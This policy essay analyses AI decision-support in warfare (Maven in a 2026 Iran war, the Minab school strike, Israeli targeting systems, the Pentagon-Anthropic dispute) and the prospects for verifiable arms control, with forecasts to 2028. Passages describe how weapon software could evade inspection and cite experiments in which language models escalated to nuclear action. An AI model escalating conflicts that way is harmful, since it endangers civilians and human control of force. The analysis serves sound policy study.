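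The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, is the US armed forces' main decision-support system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it puts drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen. Officers previously moved this information by hand among eight or nine systems.

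The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes the 1,000 as strike options that Maven produced, which may not all have led to strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets struck, which averages a little over 400 a day after the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

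Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have compiled over decades. On the first day of the war, Maven may therefore have mostly organised attacks on places that analysts had chosen years earlier.

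Armed forces clearly use AI regularly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called the war the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by such software, but he has a commercial interest in that claim.

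How far armed forces depend on AI is hard to establish. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An army that cut its targeting staff to that level could not quickly rebuild it. It might also struggle to find recruits. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, has said that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. The United States depends on Maven for speed rather than for the ability to fight. It could still bomb a country without Maven, as it did in 2003, but it probably couldn't hit 1,000 targets in a day with the staff it has now.

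Speed may also be worth less than it seemed in March. O'Connor reports that by July the American commander had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016.

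Nearly every account starts with an out-of-date record. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019 but was using software with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

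The accounts differ on whether AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed people and thought a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. In July, CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

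In September the findings of a Pentagon inquiry began to leak. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, in which officials cited outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had reduced its civilian-harm staff. Wan and colleagues blame Maven more firmly, arguing that it processed stale data and that its users in effect deferred to it.

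Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). More generally, the company says that armed forces decide how to use its targeting tools, MyJoyOnline reports.

Palantir could be right that Maven worked as intended, and the inquiry could still be right that reliance on AI contributed. Suppose reviewers have a total of 1,000 hours to check targets before a campaign opens. If the force can strike 100 targets on the first day, reviewers can spend ten hours on each. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and nobody hires more reviewers, they can spend only one hour on each, so they are more likely to miss an old error in the database even if the software works correctly.

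The September accounts deserve more weight than those from March because they draw on a longer investigation. But they rely on unnamed officials, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. It is also unclear whether commanders ordered target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

### Gaza, and the problem of missing records

Israel used comparable systems in Gaza from 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a suspect goes home. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) says that all three systems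 contributed to a large civilian death toll through error-prone use of personal data.

The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. In a reply to its critics, Palantir, which works with Israel, called the suggestion that it used Gaza as a testing ground "unfounded and inflammatory".

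The dispute is mostly about how carefully people checked the systems' output. There is less disagreement about whether Israel used them, because its military had publicised the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. The evidence supports regular use, but nobody has shown that Israel could not have fought without these systems, and its air force bombed Gaza heavily in earlier wars.

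Outsiders may never be able to measure reliance on AI decision support precisely, because armed forces don't always record it. After an American strike on 2 February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, that there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said that the military could not determine whether it had. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, though that alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

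### A supplier the Pentagon could not easily replace

General-purpose models came later and do more routine work. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it powered Maven's language tools. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reported that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that it apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school at Minab. The Decoder describes a larger role, saying Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

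In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the terms of a contract signed the previous July. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company sued, as Fortune (2026) reported. The label required Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

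The dispute began just as the war with Iran was starting, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in that war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

But a government that could not fight without Claude would probably not have banned it in the first days of a war. The Pentagon also found alternatives when SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks. By June, the government said in a court brief that the military was using Grok, made by Elon Musk's company, in Project Maven for operations against Iran (the brief is described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*). *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*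 (Akram-Boshar, 2026) notes that the government was defending Musk's data centre in that case, which gave it a reason to stress Grok's importance.

The evidence therefore suggests that armed forces regularly use general-purpose models, but not that they depend on them. The Pentagon relies on commercial companies as a group because it has no comparable model of its own, but it seems able to replace any one of them within months.

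The dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to field weapons that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden. The Pentagon may simply have objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove humans from targeting decisions altogether.

### Budgets and rules on human control

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. For weapons, the 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a category that covers many machines with a human operator.

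Budgets are evidence of what armed forces buy, which can run well ahead of what they field. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. China's spending is much harder to see. Georgetown University researchers used published contracts to estimate in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. No comparable estimate exists for Russia.

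All three governments say that humans should stay in control, but they mean different things by it.

| Country | Stated policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous weapons are legal after senior review, and a human need not approve each attack |
| China | A 2021 position paper calls for weapons to stay under human control. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How much control, and at what point |
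| Russia | Humans should keep control of autonomous weapons | Each state chooses the form of control |

The American directive is the most detailed policy, but it governs weapons. Maven proposes targets and a person makes the decision, so it falls largely outside the directive, although that person may have very little time. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that after a strike like the one on Minab, no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit or account publicly for what happened.

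## What the signals say about military AI now

"Military AI" covers too many things to have a single window for arms control. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge to keep all AI out of war with a hypothetical pledge in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. No government would have kept such a pledge, and nobody could have said exactly what it covered, since the same railways carried soldiers and civilians. But states did agree to limit particular industrial weapons, such as gas shells and expanding bullets, and some of those limits lasted. A forecaster therefore has to assess the signals separately for each restriction that states might accept.

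### Four restrictions

The table applies the signals to four possible restrictions. Rules for decision-support systems might set a minimum amount of human checking before a strike. Limits on the most capable models might require them to pass certain tests before armed forces could use them.

| Restriction | Signals that the window is closing | Signals against | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
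| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Russia and the United States resist binding rules. The latest CCW mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. Armies build drones from commercial parts. | No army is known to depend on such weapons. Most states want a treaty. | Closing for a ban that includes the main military powers, open for one among willing states |
| Rules for decision-support systems | The United States and Israel have used them heavily in war. Maven has a lasting place in the American budget. | Some rules, such as keeping records, would cost armies little. | Probably closed for strict limits, open for modest ones |
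| Human control of nuclear launch | AI is entering the systems that inform the decision. | No leader is known to want to give up the decision. China and the United States have agreed on the principle. | Open, but nobody could check compliance |
| Limits on the most capable models in military use | The United States wants to keep its lead. Civilian and military users can run the same model. | Armed forces can still replace any one model. Outsiders might be able to monitor the chips that train them. | Not yet open |

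The signals conflict most over weapons that target people. In 1995 the US Army had no doctrine for its blinding laser, and the Pentagon gave it up. Armies have not yet planned around drones that target people either, which should make a ban easier. But the Pentagon saw no military need for blinding, whereas jamming gives Russia and Ukraine a reason to want drones that can find their own targets. A rule that a person must choose each target would have the same defect as the old rules for submarines, because it would take away the weapon's advantage, in this case the ability to keep working when the radio link fails.

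Decision-support systems have a similar problem. A minimum checking time for each target might prevent another strike like the one on the school at Minab, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes Maven valuable to the United States. A more modest rule could require armed forces to record whether AI contributed to each strike. This would not slow them down much, and it would fill a gap, since the American military could not say whether AI contributed to its strike of February 2024.

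Neither the United States nor China has proposed a specific limit on military use of the most capable models. The two presidents took different positions on AI regulation at their November meeting in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. It will be hard to persuade a government to accept a limit that binds both sides equally if it thinks its lead protects it.

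### Does military AI have a last observable stage?

Two drones with the same airframe, camera and chip may differ only in their software, so that one waits for a pilot to mark a target while the other picks its own. A technician could change that software overnight. Scharre and Lamberth point out that this weakens even intrusive inspections, because after the inspectors left, a state could update its weapons far more easily than it could build new missiles.

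Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They compare this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Some researchers are trying to work out how models function internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

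Inspectors would have to establish how a piece of software behaves, and then confirm that every weapon carries that software and no other. The second task is probably easier. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that engineers might eventually monitor software continuously for changes, or build the permitted functions into the hardware. But a state that could do only the second task would know that its rival's drones all ran the same program without knowing what the program would do.

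There are four main candidates for a stage that outsiders could observe.

**Flight tests** revealed MIRVs because one missile released several warheads on different courses. A drone's flight shows its speed and range, but not whether a person chose its target, and engineers can do much of the testing in simulation. States could limit weapons' physical features instead of their autonomy. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. But such a ban would deprive Ukraine of the weapon it relies on most.

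States would give up less by agreeing to rules on visible behaviour. For example, two navies could agree on how their uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, and each could watch whether the other complied. The agreement would still be fragile, since a software update could change a ship's behaviour without warning.

**Computing hardware** is the most promising candidate, but only for large models, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers checking this training through mechanisms built into the chips. Inspectors would confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The method might suit a rule requiring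 developers to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. It still needs research, especially on how to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

Monitoring data centres would reveal little about drones, because software that recognises a person on video can run on a chip small enough for a drone to carry. Nor would it reveal much about how an army uses a large model, since the same model can summarise reports or rank targets. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

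Proving what a trained model did is possible but slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which the proof for a single run of a fairly small model took more than 13 minutes on one chip. Inspectors could use such proofs to check a sample of past runs, but a commander could not wait for one before every strike.

The opportunity to monitor hardware may also be shrinking. Monitoring is easiest while a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to these chips in November 2026, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of the ones it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. Scharre and Lamberth had warned in 2022 that export controls could push China to do this. If each country makes its own chips, monitoring them will require each to let the other inspect its chips.

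**Engagement logs** could record who approved each attack and when. Fujimoto and Benz include logs among the materials states might agree to share for inspection. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 strikes, and in 200 of them no person chose the target. An inspector who reads 100 logs at random has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if the army removes those 200 logs first, the chance falls to zero.

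Accurate logs would show whether an officer spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes on a target, which outsiders now learn mainly from leaks, but they would also show how an army finds its enemies. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is unusually severe here because the records that would best prove compliance are among those an enemy would most like to read.

**Use in war** gives the least helpful evidence. Soldiers at Ypres could see the chlorine coming, but a person under attack from a drone can't tell whether a distant pilot is steering it. Even if the drone keeps going after jammers cut its link, the pilot may have marked the target beforehand. Investigators might learn more from a captured drone with its software intact, but by then the weapon would already be in service.

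Only the training of very large models therefore has anything like the observable stage that MIRVs had. Autonomy in weapons probably has no such stage before use, unless states admit inspectors or limit the whole machine. In 1969 the House subcommittee could name a rough deadline because it knew when the American flight tests would end. A forecaster of autonomous weapons has no such date and has to rely on less precise evidence, such as orders, doctrine and new military units.

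Verification could improve if states start with modest inspections. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. But states may not use the inspection powers they create. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have never carried out a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

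### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but it set a clear limit. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) traces what followed.

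The subject was much less prominent when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the leaders discussed AI only lightly and that neither government mentioned technological competition in its official summary.

In September, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026) reports that the two leaders then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Lonergan calls these confidence-building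 measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Like the Cold War hotline, they could still prevent a misunderstanding.

The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently. Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it mentioned no military pledge. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

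Bessent's version covers much more than the 2024 statement but demands less. "Major" could exclude a single drone strike, and being "involved" is weaker than being in control. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in a minute is involved in every strike. Until the governments publish a shared text, the agreement is better evidence of goodwill than of a limit on what they can do.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a statement on nuclear risks that day, but it set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to join such talks on the grounds that it has far fewer nuclear weapons than either of the other two countries.

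Nuclear launch is still the most promising of the four subjects for an agreement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI and nuclear weapons together may offer more room for cooperation than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, although they have not formally committed to renouncing one. Only the nuclear-armed states have to agree, and their leaders would give up little because they already want to keep the power to decide on a launch.

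Each government also has a reason to want its enemy's weapons under human control. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz also cite an experiment that had five language models make decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later experiment with twelve newer models had similar results. All these models are now old, so the experiments are weak evidence about current ones, but they help explain why a government would worry about a rival that handed such decisions to AI.

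Nobody could check a promise of human control from outside. Scharre and Lamberth think an adversary probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command. To prove compliance, a state would have to expose the system that an enemy would most want to disable. Even a full inspection might miss the larger danger, which is that software can shape the decision without making it. A president may have a few minutes to respond to a warning that AI has assessed, with a list of options that AI has ranked. The 2024 statement would allow both uses of AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe existing American plans to link nuclear command and communications to a wider military network that uses AI to interpret information.

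The promise is still worth making by Meyer's test, because a state would gain little by cheating. A secret automatic launch system would not deter anyone, since the enemy would not know about it, and it could start a war by mistake. But if states would avoid such systems even without the promise, the promise restrains them less than it appears to. A commitment to keep AI out of missile warning, or to require evidence from a separate source before any launch, would restrain them more but be harder to negotiate.

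There may be time to negotiate an arms control agreement on military AI. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even though the technology changes every month. It also suggests that negotiators can cite some of the standards and tests that govern commercial AI more easily than those of a secret weapons programme, because they are already public.

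### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Forecasts about AI arms control are hard to score when they consist only of words. Watts's pessimistic forecast of 2016 has held up so far, but it did not set a date by which it could fail. Fujimoto and Benz write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", which is harder still to test. A useful forecast needs an exact question and a deadline. Reasonable estimates for four such questions might be:

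| Question, to be settled by 31 December 2028 | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the CCW's parties adopt a legally binding protocol that prohibits any autonomous weapon? | 3% | Russia and the United States can each block it, and the expert group works until 2028 |
| Will at least 40 states sign a binding treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, that bans autonomous weapons that target people? | 10% | The landmine ban took about a year once its supporters left the CCW, but this time they have agreed to stay until 2028 |
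| Will China and the United States publish matching commitments to human control of nuclear launch, beyond the 2024 statement? | 40% | Both accept the principle and their leaders meet often, but they described their last meeting differently |
| Will China and the United States agree on a binding limit on military use of the most capable models? | 2% | Neither has proposed one, and nobody knows how to check it |

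These numbers are rough, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve any of the three small ones. The third depends most on near-term events, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Closed, closing, not yet open, or waiting for a disaster

People who disagree about the future of AI arms control often have different restrictions in mind. Four positions are worth taking seriously, and events by the end of 2028 could provide evidence against each of them.

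The main reason to think the window has closed is that limits on military AI would be hard to verify. Governments can change their minds about a weapon, as the United States did about gas in 1922, but that would not make software visible to inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI to biological weapons. Many governments and companies do biological research, the knowledge has spread worldwide, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Decades of negotiation have not produced a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, and AI is likely to be harder because software is intangible and changes quickly. Armies have also seen what AI can do in Ukraine and Iran, which will make them reluctant to give it up.

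This argument is strong against a verified ban that includes every major power. It is weaker against limits that need no verification, such as the ban on biological weapons, though states have violated that ban. The position would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, Russia or the United States accepted a draft that prohibited an autonomous weapon it already owned or had ordered.

Those who think the window is still closing can argue that armies do not yet depend on everything they can build. Drones that choose their own targets are still rare, so a ban would take little away from most armed forces today. Each new unit, training course and contract will make a ban harder to accept. If Perry World House is right that armed forces absorb AI slowly, this will take years, and negotiators have some time left. The history of MIRVs supports this view, because delay made a test ban less attractive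 to the Soviet Union.

This position would be weaker if, by the end of 2028, no army had written doctrine or formed permanent units for weapons that select people as targets, although the technology was available. That would suggest that armies were holding back for their own reasons and that delay was doing negotiators little harm. A cheap defence that made such drones much less useful would also weaken the position.

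Fujimoto and Benz make the clearest case that the window has not yet opened. Governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and nobody can verify a limit on how it behaves. Perry World House observes that states also like to keep their options open while adopting a new technology. On this view, negotiators who push for a treaty now will get nothing or a badly drafted one, like the gas ban of 1899, so they should start with channels for handling incidents and research on verification, then return when governments know what they would be giving up. Nuclear arms control also came late, after the superpowers had built large arsenals and the American lead had narrowed.

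This fits the most capable models better than it fits drones. It also assumes that governments will become more willing to accept limits as they learn what AI can do. Governments did become more willing with gas, but not with submarines. If, by the end of 2028, several armies were routinely using weapons that select people as targets and their governments still refused to negotiate, experience would have led to adoption rather than restraint.

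The last position is that a disaster will reopen the window, and the best evidence for it comes from Baker's history. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons even though inspectors were visiting the country. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the inspection system. A disaster can therefore change both what states want and what they will let inspectors see. Baker recommends building a limited verification system for AI in advance, so that governments can extend it quickly when they have the political will.

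A disaster involving AI might be harder to learn from. Everyone could see that the inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, but officials and companies still disagree about whether AI contributed to the deaths at Minab. Fujimoto and Benz also cite the researcher Chris Meserole's warning that if an AI system causes an accident that looks like an attack, the government responsible may be unable to explain what happened in time to prevent retaliation.

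The strike on Minab has led to no international limit in nine months, which is some evidence against this position, though weak because the Pentagon has not published its findings. A better test would be a disaster that an official inquiry publicly blamed on military AI. If that happened by the end of 2027 and the main military powers had accepted no new limit a year later, the position would be much harder to defend. If no such disaster happens, supporters can keep holding the position regardless of other events.
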